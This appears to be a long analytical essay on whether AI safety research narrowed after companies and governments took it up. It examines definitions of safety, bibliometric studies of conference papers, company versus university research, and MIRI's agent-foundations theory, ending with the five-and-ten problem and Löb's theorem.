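# Whether AI safety research narrows once labs and governments adopt it

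## What it means for a research field to narrow

AI safety is research that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It started among philosophers and theorists, many of them outside universities, but AI companies, government institutes and mainstream machine-learning researchers now do most of it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen to humanity if machines became smarter than people. In 2016, a group of machine-learning researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned part of that worry into five technical problems that a programmer could start working on: avoiding unwanted side effects, preventing systems from gaming their reward signal, supervising tasks that people cannot easily check, learning safely by trial and error, and handling situations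 unlike the training data. Companies built up safety teams, and from 2023 governments opened safety institutes to test advanced AI and study its risks.

Institutionalisation is the process by which ideas gain permanent staff, budgets, procedures and legal standing inside organisations. AI safety has gone through a good deal of it in about ten years, and people disagree about what the field has lost as a result. Some suspect that whole lines of inquiry were dropped as the work moved into companies and ministries, and that researchers who once defined the problem now answer questions set by others. Others think a young science is maturing. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because "narrowing" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

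### What counts as AI safety

Whether AI safety has narrowed depends on what the field included to begin with, and there is no agreement on that. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) distinguishes three definitions. On the broadest, a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which includes both work on biased hiring software and work on machines that escape human control. Many people in the field profess this definition but act on a narrower one, which limits the subject to catastrophes that future systems might cause. A third definition makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering, the discipline of finding hazards in a built system, estimating how likely they are and reducing the risk. This definition excludes arguments about whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power, philosophical work on what an AI ought to be aligned with,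 and proposals to license large models.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad definition on two grounds. First, it explains why such different projects sit in one field. Most technical work consists of experiments on existing models, and a language model produces hate speech for the same reason that it produces bomb-making instructions, which is the text it learned from. Second, they argue that a research community will prevent more harm if it ranks projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent than if it rules some out in advance. This second argument is weaker than it looks because they stipulate that the broad community chooses on merit, which almost guarantees their conclusion. A broad label might not make real funders and laboratories choose that way. To readers who fear that work on catastrophes would lose out, they reply that it would keep its priority if it earned it,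 though they suspect that it would not.

The choice of definition settles some disputes about narrowing before anyone gathers data. The catastrophic definition excludes work on discrimination, so a decline in that work would not count as narrowing, and the same is true of theoretical work under the engineering definition. Even the broad definition excludes some research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that safety research usually assumes that some outcome is harmful and that people can measure whether it has happened. Research that challenges those assumptions often falls outside the field, as do many questions about power and legitimacy, such as who has the right to deploy a system.

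Policymakers have also used "safety" to mean different things. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights put discrimination and independent audits under the heading of safety, while California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial damage. As Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety*, a model could satisfy either text and fail the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a term that different groups can share without agreeing on what it means. This helps them work together, but it also lets an organisation adopt the word without much of its content, or keep the content and drop the word, as the British and American governments did when they renamed their safety institutes.

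### The field before adoption

The best-known study of the early AI safety community gives little support to the idea that the field was wide open until companies and governments narrowed it. *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, describes an "epistemic community", meaning people who share both values and ways of producing knowledge. It examines four places where members produced knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Their shared ideas came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources; longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future; and the study of threats to human survival.

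*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) interprets the study by Ahmed and colleagues as showing that close ties and shared jargon gave a fairly small group a lot of influence, which created a risk of intellectual monoculture. Ahmed and colleagues were not neutral. Their paper appeared in a special issue whose theme, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, was how a few rich industrialists constrain what computer scientists can say. The paper also describes practices rather than counting topics, so it can't show how many questions the early field pursued. But *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites other critics with a similar complaint, who thought that the field's ties to effective altruism and longtermism bred ideological sameness and kept outsiders out.

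Early AI safety research was open to very strange questions about minds, decisions and the distant future, but much less open to people who cared about other harms. Adoption by companies and governments could therefore have narrowed the range of theoretical questions it studied while bringing in a wider range of people.

### Three claims that come apart

A field narrows in share when a line of research becomes a smaller fraction of it, even if that line's output does not fall. It narrows in range when the line shrinks in absolute terms or stops. The remaining claim is that researchers lose influence over problem framing, which covers what the problem is, whose harm counts and which solutions people consider. This can happen even if they all keep their jobs.

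In a hypothetical country, forty researchers work on flood safety. Twenty ask whether anyone should live on the flood plain, and twenty measure the strength of levees. The government sets up a levee inspectorate, and ten years later twenty people still work on the first question, but 180 work on levees. The flood-plain group has gone from half the field to a tenth of it, though none of its members stopped work. If the planning ministry still consults the group before releasing land for building, the group has also kept its influence on how flood safety is framed.

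Now suppose that the flood-plain group doubles to forty researchers while the levee group stays at twenty, so the flood-plain group's share of the field rises from half to two-thirds. Meanwhile, parliament passes a law that defines flood safety as the height of a levee, and inspectors' forms have no space for anything else. The flood-plain researchers can no longer affect what the country treats as the problem, even though their number and share have both grown.

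Or suppose that parliament takes the researchers' advice and bans building on the plain. The researchers regard the question as settled and move to other subjects. Their line of research has stopped altogether, and the law now reflects their framing.

Conceptual research defines problems, builds theory or argues about aims. Operational work is the testing, monitoring and procedures that an organisation runs routinely. Complaints about narrowing usually concern a shift from conceptual to operational work, and the evidence people cite first is each kind's share of the research. In a fast-growing discipline, a topic's share can fall even when its output doesn't. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 1,898 papers accepted in 2020 and 5,286 in 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. A topic that held steady at fifty papers a year there would have lost nearly two-thirds of its share.

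### Three ways to use research

People can use a field's research heavily even when it has little effect on how anyone thinks. Carol Weiss, who spent years studying how American officials used social research, supplied much of the vocabulary for describing this. Her 1979 article lists seven meanings of "using" research, which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* sets out. Later writers reduced them to three. In instrumental use, someone acts on a finding to settle a particular decision. In conceptual use, research changes how people understand a problem, though often no one can name the study responsible. In symbolic use, an official cites research to defend a position already taken, or commissions a study to deflect criticism or delay action.

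Weiss thought that instrumental use was rare because it requires a well-defined decision, officials with the authority to make it, and findings that are clear, arrive on time and do not offend strong political interests. When it does happen, it mostly affects low-level decisions. In her view, most social research influenced policy through conceptual use, which she called enlightenment. This did not require researchers to share the officials' goals. Carrie Conaway, recommending an earlier article by Weiss, highlights the same idea, that officials turn to research less for solutions than to orient themselves to a problem.

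Officials can therefore most easily make direct use of research that accepts the decision as they have already framed it. A safety institute could run a hundred tests a year, each informing some decision, while nobody in the ministry reads anything that would lead them to test for something else. Symbolic use may also rise, since a minister can cite a testing laboratory as evidence of action. AI safety is probably more exposed to this than the social science Weiss had in mind. She argued that social research seldom produces technology that others can replicate, whereas AI safety research produces test suites and training methods that others can reuse.

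Losing conceptual influence need not be a bad thing, however. AcaWiki also records Weiss's warning that enlightenment spreads wrong generalisations along with good ones.

### Why adoption might narrow a field

The simplest suggested cause of narrowing is money. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (late 2025) reports that most AI safety organisations depend on donors with ties to effective altruism. It says that one of these donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy, and Transformer's own main funder), has given more than $205 million since January 2024. Employers can also steer research. An anonymous former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers before publication, and that people avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. This is one person's account, but the mechanism is plausible, and a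 list of published papers would not show which projects people had avoided.

In *Governing Science*, Gläser and Laudel (2016) reviewed research on whether funding and management change what scientists study, and concluded that little is known. Critics have long accused grant panels of choosing safe, mainstream proposals, but Gläser and Laudel found studies in which panels with suitable instructions picked out exceptional work. Very few researchers had checked whether the content of science changed as a result.

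A field can also narrow because people favor work they can measure. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that technical work is much easier to do, and to assess, on systems that already exist. A manager who has to defend a budget every year has good reason to prefer such work. Elzinga (2010), in *New Public Management, science policy and the orchestration of university research*, gives an example from medicine. Clinics paid by measured performance can earn more from quick extra visits by fairly healthy people than from looking after old people with chronic illnesses. Universities usually count publications and citations, which in Elzinga's view measure researchers' visibility and only loosely their quality.

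Organisations also face pressure to become alike. In *The iron cage revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three kinds. Coercive pressure comes from governments and from organisations that others depend on. Mimetic pressure leads managers to imitate organisations that look successful or legitimate. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members train alike and carry their habits from job to job. In the abstract of a 2000 reprint, DiMaggio and Powell list unclear goals and technical uncertainty among the conditions that affect this process, and AI safety has plenty of both. But they did not test their hypotheses in the article, according to AcaWiki's summary.

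In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Philip Selznick used the word "co-optation" for what an organisation does when it brings outsiders into its leadership or policy-making to head off a threat. Applied to a research field, the idea suggests that critics who join a company or a ministry gain access but lose some of their freedom to object. Outsiders can also change the organisation they join. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal development agency, took in local farming interests, which then shifted its agricultural policy in their favour.

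Finally, the standards for good research may change. In the 1980s Aant Elzinga, a Swedish scholar of science policy, gave the name "epistemic drift" to a slow shift in which researchers come to judge work by its relevance to outside users as well as, or instead of, their own discipline's standards. A question can be dropped without anyone forbidding it, because younger researchers stop thinking of it as serious. Elzinga (2003), in *Some Current Changes in the Conditions of Research*, similarly describes market norms being added to academic ones, but concedes that serious empirical studies are scarce and that some fail to find the deep change people claim.

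### What else could have happened

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) offers a rival to all of these accounts that requires no outside pressure. Kuhn argued that a science matures when its members stop arguing about fundamentals and start solving puzzles within a shared framework, and that this makes detailed progress possible. Such a field looks narrower from outside even if no company or government has ever taken an interest in it.

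A field may also narrow because some approaches failed. Researchers drop a line of work when it has produced little for ten years, and they may do so just as money arrives for something else, which makes the money look like the cause. This is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because organisations also tend to pay for approaches that seem to work.

Adoption might also widen a field. *Studying People to Study AI* describes AI safety as having expanded, in response to its critics, into technical AI governance (technical work that supports rules for AI) and system safety, which studies how whole organisations, as well as single components, cause accidents. Applications to MATS, a training programme for newcomers to safety research, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. More researchers do not necessarily study a wider range of questions, and Transformer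 itself complains that research bunches into a few small clusters. Still, a well-funded field can afford to continue unfashionable work if someone wants to.

Gläser and Laudel argue that only systematic comparison can establish what causes a field to narrow. Fields such as bioethics and computer security are useful comparisons because governments adopted them decades ago, so we can see how they developed afterward. Four questions make the cases comparable.

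1. What did researchers study before adoption, and what did they study afterwards? The "before" needs as much evidence as the "after", or a golden age slips in unexamined.
2. Who chose the questions? It could be the researchers, a funder, an employer or a legislature, and the person who signs the grant is not always the one who decides.
3. What else could explain the change? If a line of work had stalled before the money came, or faded just as fast in places that nobody adopted, then adoption is a poor explanation.
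4. Who could reopen the framing? Somebody may still have the standing to make the organisation change what it treats as the problem, and a way of doing it that does not depend on the goodwill of those who would rather leave things as they are.

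## What safety papers study: conferences and companies

*Whose Safety?* reports that about one in every two hundred papers at the leading AI conferences dealt with AI safety in 2020, and one in sixteen did in 2025. The field as a whole therefore did not shrink after companies and governments took it up. It is harder to say what happened to the mix of topics within it, and the same papers can support opposite answers depending on how one counts them.

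The study covers 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences are in machine learning, three in language processing and three in AI ethics. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as safety, ethics, reliability, or general machine learning. Another model from the same family re-read the 8,374 papers in the first two classes, discarded those that raised safety or ethics only as a side note, and assigned a main topic to each of the rest. That left 2,182 safety papers, 34 of them from 2020 and 1,282 from 2025. The largest proportional increase was from 160 papers in 2023 to 580 in 2024.

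Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro ran the study to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and found that it almost never does. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names a Black community. Silva and Oduro concede that this is partly because they classified most work on social bias in language models as ethics rather than safety. So they also looked at all 254 papers that focus on race, whatever their class, and found that only three describe the harm in safety terms.

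### Where the line around safety falls

*Whose Safety?* defines safety narrowly, based on the policies that AI companies publish about severe risks. Its definition covers misuse, loss of control, catastrophe and systems that pursue the wrong goals, but leaves out most work on making ordinary models reliable. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* uses a broader definition. It matched papers against 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to check the matches. The resulting 6,442 papers came from twelve conferences and were split almost evenly between safety and ethics.

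The two collections overlap, but the studies often disagree about which papers count as safety. Of 1,882 papers that the earlier study labelled as safety, the later one labelled only 27% as safety and nearly all the others as reliability or general machine learning. They agreed on 81% of ethics papers. A trend in the earlier study's safety papers therefore need not appear in the later study's.

The labels are also somewhat noisy. When a model from a different company reclassified a sample of the papers, its labels matched the study's on topic group 85% of the time. After correcting for chance, agreement was lower on whether safety was central or incidental to a paper. One person then judged 131 disagreements between the models and sided with the study's labels in 73% of them. The labels are good enough to establish that safety papers multiplied, but they are less reliable for arguments that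 rest on six or eight papers, as the best-known one does.

### Six papers and eight papers

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised reasoning agents, meant to apply to any advanced AI however engineers build it. It was one of the main topics in the early field. According to *Whose Safety?*, its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. People who believe that adoption pushed theory out of AI safety could cite this decline as evidence.

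But the percentages need multiplying out:

- 2020: 17.6% of 34 papers is 6 papers.
- 2025: 0.6% of 1,282 papers is 8 papers.

The number of papers on agent foundations went up. The study found 37 across all six years, including 23 in the four years between the first and last, or just under six a year. The topic was rare at these conferences from the start and remained rare while the research around it grew rapidly.

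The ten conferences accepted six agent foundations papers in 2020, or 0.09% of all the papers they accepted, and eight in 2025, or 0.04%. This share fell by about half because the conferences nearly tripled in size. Agent foundations' share of safety papers fell by more than 96%, and nearly all of that drop came from growth in the number of other safety papers.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, also lost share. Together with a few closely related papers on monitoring, it fell from 56% of safety papers to 33%, even though the number of these papers grew from 19 to more than 400.

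In the conference record, agent foundations' share of safety papers fell, but its range did not narrow. That should give its supporters little comfort, because the number of safety papers grew 38-fold and almost none of the added papers were on this topic, whether because the theory had stalled or because no one would fund it. The 2020 share is also uncertain, since each paper that year counted for three percentage points. If the model had put three of the six agent foundations papers under another heading, the starting share would have been 9%. The study flags any year with fewer than fifty safety papers as unstable.

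Conferences were never the main venue for agent foundations research, so it could have declined or grown on the field's early web forums without changing the figures of six and eight.

The same arithmetic applies to a hand-compiled table of 323 events in the history of AI safety from 2005 to June 2026. Foundations and strategy account for 67% of the events up to 2013 and only 6% of those since 2024, mostly because the total grew. The count went from six of nine events to about five of the 82 that were not grants, and the later period is less than a third as long. The table also reflects what its compiler could find, and a 2009 workshop leaves fewer traces than a recent company announcement.

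### How many topics is that?

A more ambitious way to measure narrowing is to ask how many topics a field effectively has. If a field has four topics of equal size, the answer should be four. If one of the four takes up nearly all the papers, the answer should be close to one. Ecologists and economists have a standard formula for this, the exponential of Shannon entropy:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of papers in topic i. The yearly shares in *Whose Safety?* allow the calculation for four coarse groups.

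| Group | Share in 2020 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% | 32.5% |
| Robustness, capability control and threat modelling | 18% | 60% |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 0.6% |
| Everything else | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| **Effective number of topics** | **3.2** | **2.4** |

For 2020, the four terms of the sum are 0.325, 0.309, 0.306 and 0.210. They add up to about 1.15, and the exponential of 1.15 is about 3.2. For 2025, the terms are 0.365, 0.306, 0.031 and 0.184. They add up to about 0.89, and the exponential of 0.89 is about 2.4. By this measure, the variety of AI safety research fell by about a quarter in five years.

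The second row is a problem because it combines three groups that the study lists as separate topics and that are not obviously one subject. One is robustness and defence, which is mainly red-teaming, or attacking a model to find out what makes it misbehave. Another is labelled "capability control", but all 398 of its papers are about alignment training, which means training a model to behave as its developers or users want. The third covers threat modelling, safeguards and evaluations, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

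The study doesn't give yearly shares for each of the three groups, so the 2025 split is a guess based on their six-year totals of 549, 398 and 259 papers. Almost two-thirds of those papers date from 2025, so the proportions that year were probably similar. They would divide the 60% into roughly 27%, 20% and 13%, which would make the effective number of topics in 2025 about 4.6.

The combined group had only about six papers in 2020. Splitting them evenly into three topics, the most varied arrangement possible, would give an effective number of only 3.8 topics for that year. After the split, the effective number therefore rises from at most 3.8 to about 4.6, so the apparent loss of variety becomes a gain.

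The result depends on the categories, and neither result is the true one. Finer categories tend to make the later year look more diverse, because 34 papers are too few to fill nineteen topics, while 1,282 are enough. Coarse categories hide real differences. The choice of categories also depends on what a person worries about. Someone who fears that the field has stopped asking what an advanced AI would be like in principle will see red-teaming and alignment training as the same practical work on chatbots, while a company engineer will see two different jobs. A diversity score for AI safety therefore means little unless the reader knows who chose the categories and why.

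### Few people, few products

*Whose Safety?* also recorded what kinds of evidence each paper used, and these results depend less on how one groups the topics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 94% relied on automated metrics, meaning scores that a computer can calculate without asking anyone. Only 1.1% included a human study, 0.8% (about 17 papers) drew on a system that people were actually using, and 0.4% audited one. Among ethics papers, 69% used automated metrics, but 10.5% included human studies and about 5% examined deployed systems.

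About 11% of safety papers mention harm to individuals or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The share is 22% for safety papers on red-teaming and 2% for those on interpretability.

The share of safety papers that mention harm to people was 10.6% in 2020–22 and 11.3% in 2023–25, so it barely changed while the field grew more than thirtyfold. If safety research at conferences neglects people, it already did so when the field was tiny. The timing therefore doesn't strongly support blaming any such neglect on institutions that like numbers.

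The study also lacks a comparison with ordinary machine learning, because it recorded evidence only for safety and ethics papers. Most papers at machine-learning conferences report benchmark scores whatever their subject, and about 97% of the safety papers appeared at machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Only 63 appeared at the three ethics conferences. The study therefore can't show whether the 94% reflects something about safety research or just the conventions of the conferences where it is published.

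The two groups of researchers also do not work together much. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* mapped who writes papers with whom and found that 83% of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics. A small number of people connect the two fields. Removing the hundred best-connected authors from the map raised the figure to 86%, and removing the top four hundred raised it to 91%. The map combines data from 2020 to 2025, so it cannot show whether the groups separated as safety grew or were separate from the start.

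Papers on the dangers that make headlines are also scarce at conferences. *Whose Safety?* counted only 28 papers, 1.3% of the total, whose main topic was biological risk, dangerous-capability evaluation (testing whether a model could help cause severe harm), scheming and deception by AI systems, or control (keeping a system safe even if it has the wrong aims). But papers were classified by main topic, not by why they were written, and a researcher who fears deceptive AI may well work on interpretability. Much testing for dangerous capabilities also appears in company and government reports that are never presented at conferences.

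### Who is doing the growing

The AI Safety Research Tracker, a public dataset presented in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), covers fewer conferences but a longer period. A language model classified all 55,794 papers that the three biggest machine-learning conferences have accepted since 2019, and labelled 2,328 of them as safety papers. The number of safety papers grew from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, and their share of accepted papers grew from 0.3% to 8.3%. The 2026 figures include only two of the three conferences.

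The two datasets show the same broad trend, and both contain very little work on agent foundations. The tracker has 27 papers on it in eight years. But the datasets differ on what safety researchers were studying before the boom. In *Whose Safety?*, interpretability and understanding made up more than half of safety papers in 2020, and work on attacking and constraining models overtook them later. In the tracker, adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to fool them) was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability passed it in 2023.

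The most likely explanation is again the choice of which papers count as safety research. *Whose Safety?* excluded robustness work on narrow image classifiers, which was common in those years. The early field was so small that including or excluding a few dozen papers can change the picture of what it studied. The tracker has only 105 safety papers from 2020 to 2022, so any account of early AI safety research at conferences rests on little evidence.

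The tracker's makers searched the papers' first pages and acknowledgements for a list of safety organisations, training programmes, funders and AI companies. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text was available had one, or 16%. The number of linked papers grew thirtyfold, but most of the growth in safety papers came from those without a link. The search probably missed about a tenth of the links, which is too few to change this finding.

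Roughly five papers in six had no visible link to an employer or donor of the kind that might tell researchers what to work on, which complicates the simplest explanation for narrowing. If companies shaped this literature, they mostly did so indirectly, by releasing the models that researchers study and writing the papers they cite. Among papers with a link, Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51, and 120 credit Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

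The main limitation of *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which it acknowledges, is that it excludes workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which make up a large part of safety research. It recommends treating its numbers as a record of how AI safety enters mainstream machine learning. That seems right, and the same caution applies to *Whose Safety?*.

### Companies against universities

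If adoption narrows research, companies should study a narrower range of questions than universities do. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) tested this fairly directly in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. They divided credit for each paper by author affiliation, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half an OpenAI paper.

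Company research concentrated on alignment and testing, which mostly concern a model before its release. Universities did most of the research on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues searched all the generative AI papers for risks that arise once people use a product, such as misinformation, bad medical advice and addictive design. Only 4% of company papers touched on any of these risks.

The figure for universities is also low, at 6%, so both groups mostly ignored these risks. Because the universities published more than twice as much, the counts are easier to compare on a common scale.

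| Subject | University papers | Per 1,000 | Company papers | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 15 | 8 | 5 |
| Medicine | 53 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Finance | 36 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Made-up facts and coding errors | 28 | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 16 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Companies wrote about misinformation and medicine a third as often as universities did, and about made-up facts and coding errors twice as often. This looks very much like commercial interest, since customers will notice when a chatbot invents a court case and will blame the company that sold it. But companies also devoted a larger share of their generative AI research to safety and reliability than universities did (16% against 12%), so they do not seem to be retreating from the risks of real products in general.

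The counts come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts, and they are small enough that a different list of keywords could change them. Strauss and colleagues also report that the collection seems to lack OpenAI's main paper on training language models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations.

An earlier survey, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), covered only companies. It collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024 on how to develop AI without large-scale accidents or misuse. Thirty-one of them, or 39%, were about using human feedback to train models. Another 19 were about interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 about safety evaluations. Seven other categories shared the remaining 11 papers. There were no papers on controlling untrusted systems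 or on multi-agent safety, which deals with what happens when AI systems interact.

The zero for multi-agent safety is partly due to how the survey searched for papers. DeepMind had a team on game theory and multi-agent systems and had built a set of tests for cooperation. The survey missed these papers because the first author worked elsewhere, DeepMind's website did not link to them, or a title like "Melting Pot 2.0" contained none of the keywords. Delaney and colleagues explain this, but a reader who sees only their summary table could easily take the zero at face value.

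Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company would gain from each line of research, in reputation, in dealing with regulators and in the usefulness of its products. Human feedback scores well because it makes a chatbot more helpful as well as safer. Model organisms, AI systems that researchers deliberately build with a flaw such as deceptiveness in order to study it, score badly because they add nothing to a product and might alarm the public or lead to a lawsuit. Delaney and colleagues expected the topic to remain unattractive to companies, although they thought Anthropic might continue with it anyway. Anthropic did, and has published several prominent studies of this kind. Incentives explain much of what companies study, but a company whose staff care about a question can evidently pursue it for years against its apparent interests.

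### Universities are a poor control group

The best evidence that companies do narrower research is about AI in general, and it is now several years old. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, studied AI preprints posted up to August 2020. They used an algorithm to identify more than 500 topics from words that tend to occur together, rather than drawing up categories by hand. They measured diversity by how evenly papers spread across the topics, by how different the topics are from one another, and by a combination of the two. They repeated the analysis with a different algorithm, with 200 to 400 topics, and with equal numbers of papers from each year. The results of all the counts of safety papers depend more on who chose the categories.

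By most of the researchers' measures, AI research became more diverse after 2012 but stopped diversifying around 2017. To compare companies with everyone else, they drew repeated samples of 1,000 papers from each group, so that the number of papers each group published could not distort the result. Papers with company authors were less diverse on every measure. Companies focused more on deep learning, advertising and recommendation systems, and less on health, ethics and older AI methods.

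The evidence for the gap is weaker at the level of individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations, adjusting for how much each one published. The difference between companies and other organisations was statistically significant in only five of the eighteen versions of the calculation they ran. The organisations with the narrowest research included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford.

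All four of those universities are among the six that Strauss and colleagues used as their academic comparison. This may be one reason they found companies and universities paying similarly little attention to the risks of products in use. A comparison with less famous universities, or with ones outside the United States, might have shown a wider gap.

Leading universities are also probably too dependent on companies to show what AI research would look like without them. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), a study of how norms in AI research have changed, cites estimates that 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight into industry and that companies built all ten of the largest models of 2023. Doctoral students who want jobs at companies have a reason to study what companies care about, and they may need a company's model to do their research. If companies influence universities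 in this way, we would expect university and company research to be similar, so the similarity does not show whether companies narrowed the field.

### Why adoption is hard to pick out

Safety papers multiplied in the same few years that ChatGPT came out (in late 2022), language models took over much of AI research, companies hired safety staff, and governments opened safety institutes. Any of these changes could explain a rise in safety papers in 2023, so its timing alone can't identify the cause.

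The rise of language models is the most serious alternative to adoption as an explanation for narrowing, because it produced the same pattern in fields where no such adoption took place. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) follows the leading topics at five AI conferences from 2017 to 2025. At one of them, papers on large language models went from almost none to about 445 a year. Machine translation, once the dominant subject there, peaked around 2019 and then levelled off. Smaller topics, such as correcting grammar or finding people's names in a text, stayed at about the same low number of papers and shrank as a share of the total. Grammar correction had no government institute devoted to it, yet its record looks much like that of agent foundations, with a small, steady number of papers at a conference that kept growing.

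Research on the limitations of language models shifted in a similar way. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of that research, found that bias and fairness lost share after mid-2023, while security risks, hallucination and alignment rose steeply and then levelled off. Government interest in catastrophic risk could have caused this, but so could the millions of people who had started using chatbots and were running into new problems.

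Strauss and colleagues attribute the emphasis on testing models before release partly to commercial motives and partly to the philosophy of existential risk, in which the model itself is the source of danger and the business around it gets less attention. If they are right, some of the narrowness that critics find in company research began with the early theorists, and companies adopted it along with the people they hired. Their data cannot separate the two influences, but the explanation is plausible and fits the share of safety papers that mention harm to people, which has stayed flat at 11%.

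A deeper problem is that all of the safety datasets start too late to show the field before adoption. OpenAI and DeepMind had been doing safety research for years by 2020, so the 34 papers from that year show an early stage of adoption, at conferences where many of the original researchers had never published. A better study would take researchers who joined a company in, say, 2021 and compare their later work with that of researchers who had similar publications but did not join one. Even that would be imperfect, because companies choose whom to hire and may prefer people whose work was already moving towards the company's interests.

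### What companies do not publish

All of these studies count public documents, but companies keep much of their work private. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons. Some safety techniques also make a model more capable, so publishing them helps competitors. Others could be useful to foreign governments. A paper on how a company blocks attacks may teach attackers what they have to get around. Sometimes a team does not want to spend two months writing a paper. *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a forum post about the survey, adds that counting papers is a crude measure because it ignores their quality and misses valuable work that never becomes a paper.

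Secrecy may also be growing. Strauss and colleagues found signs that several institutions published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. They cite press reports that DeepMind was holding papers back for competitive reasons, and note that it had taken charge of Gemini, Google's main AI product. So if a company stops publishing on a topic, it may have dropped the work or may still be doing it privately.

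Nobody knows how including the missing research would change the results. Klinger and colleagues expected it to be mostly applied, which would make AI research look even less varied. But Delaney and colleagues missed one company's work on multi-agent systems, which shows that the company does more kinds of research than its listed safety papers cover. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the reports that companies issue with new models, which contain many of the dangerous-capability tests that are rare at conferences.

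The gap matters most for research on products in use. A company that runs a popular chatbot can see how people talk to it, where it fails and which safeguards they get around. Outsiders have only press reports of accidents and the occasional published batch of conversations. The scarcity of papers on deployed systems therefore does not prove that no one studies them. Companies may study them constantly and keep the results private. If so, only the set of questions that outsiders can check has narrowed. Strauss and colleagues propose legislation that would give approved academics limited samples of company records, let accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements, and allow regulators to demand the rest.

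## Theory of idealised agents and the turn to experiments

Most work on agent foundations took place outside conferences, so conference counts cannot explain why the field stayed so small. The field was based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which made the subject its main focus in 2013 and parted with its agent foundations team in 2024. MIRI's history is therefore a good place to look for signs that adoption by companies and governments pushed theory out of AI safety.

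### An agent inside its own world

Most theories of rational choice treat an agent like someone playing a video game. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls this player Alexei. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't part of the game. AIXI, a formula that no computer could run, describes a perfect Alexei. He considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

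A real AI would be more like their other character, Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't carry a full model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything else, so she can alter herself, perhaps for the worse, and parts of her may develop aims of their own. Her decision is also a fact about the world, so it is unclear what it would mean for her to have chosen differently. MIRI's researchers wanted to know how an agent in Emmy's position should reason.

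The five-and-ten problem shows how badly this can fail. A program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and is designed to get as much money as possible. It has access to its own code and the code of its tiny world, which pays out whichever bill it takes. Before choosing, it spends a long time searching for proofs about how much each choice would pay. If it finds a proof that the $5 pays more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. The program ends up taking the $5, even though it seems certain to take the $10.

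1. Let P be the sentence "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing".
2. Suppose P has a proof. The program will eventually find it and take the $5.
3. The first half of P is then true. So is the second half, because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false, and the program does not take the $10.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The program can work this out for itself.
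5. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, says that a system able to prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. In symbols, □(□P → P) → □P, where □ means "there is a proof that".
6. The program therefore proves P and takes the $5.

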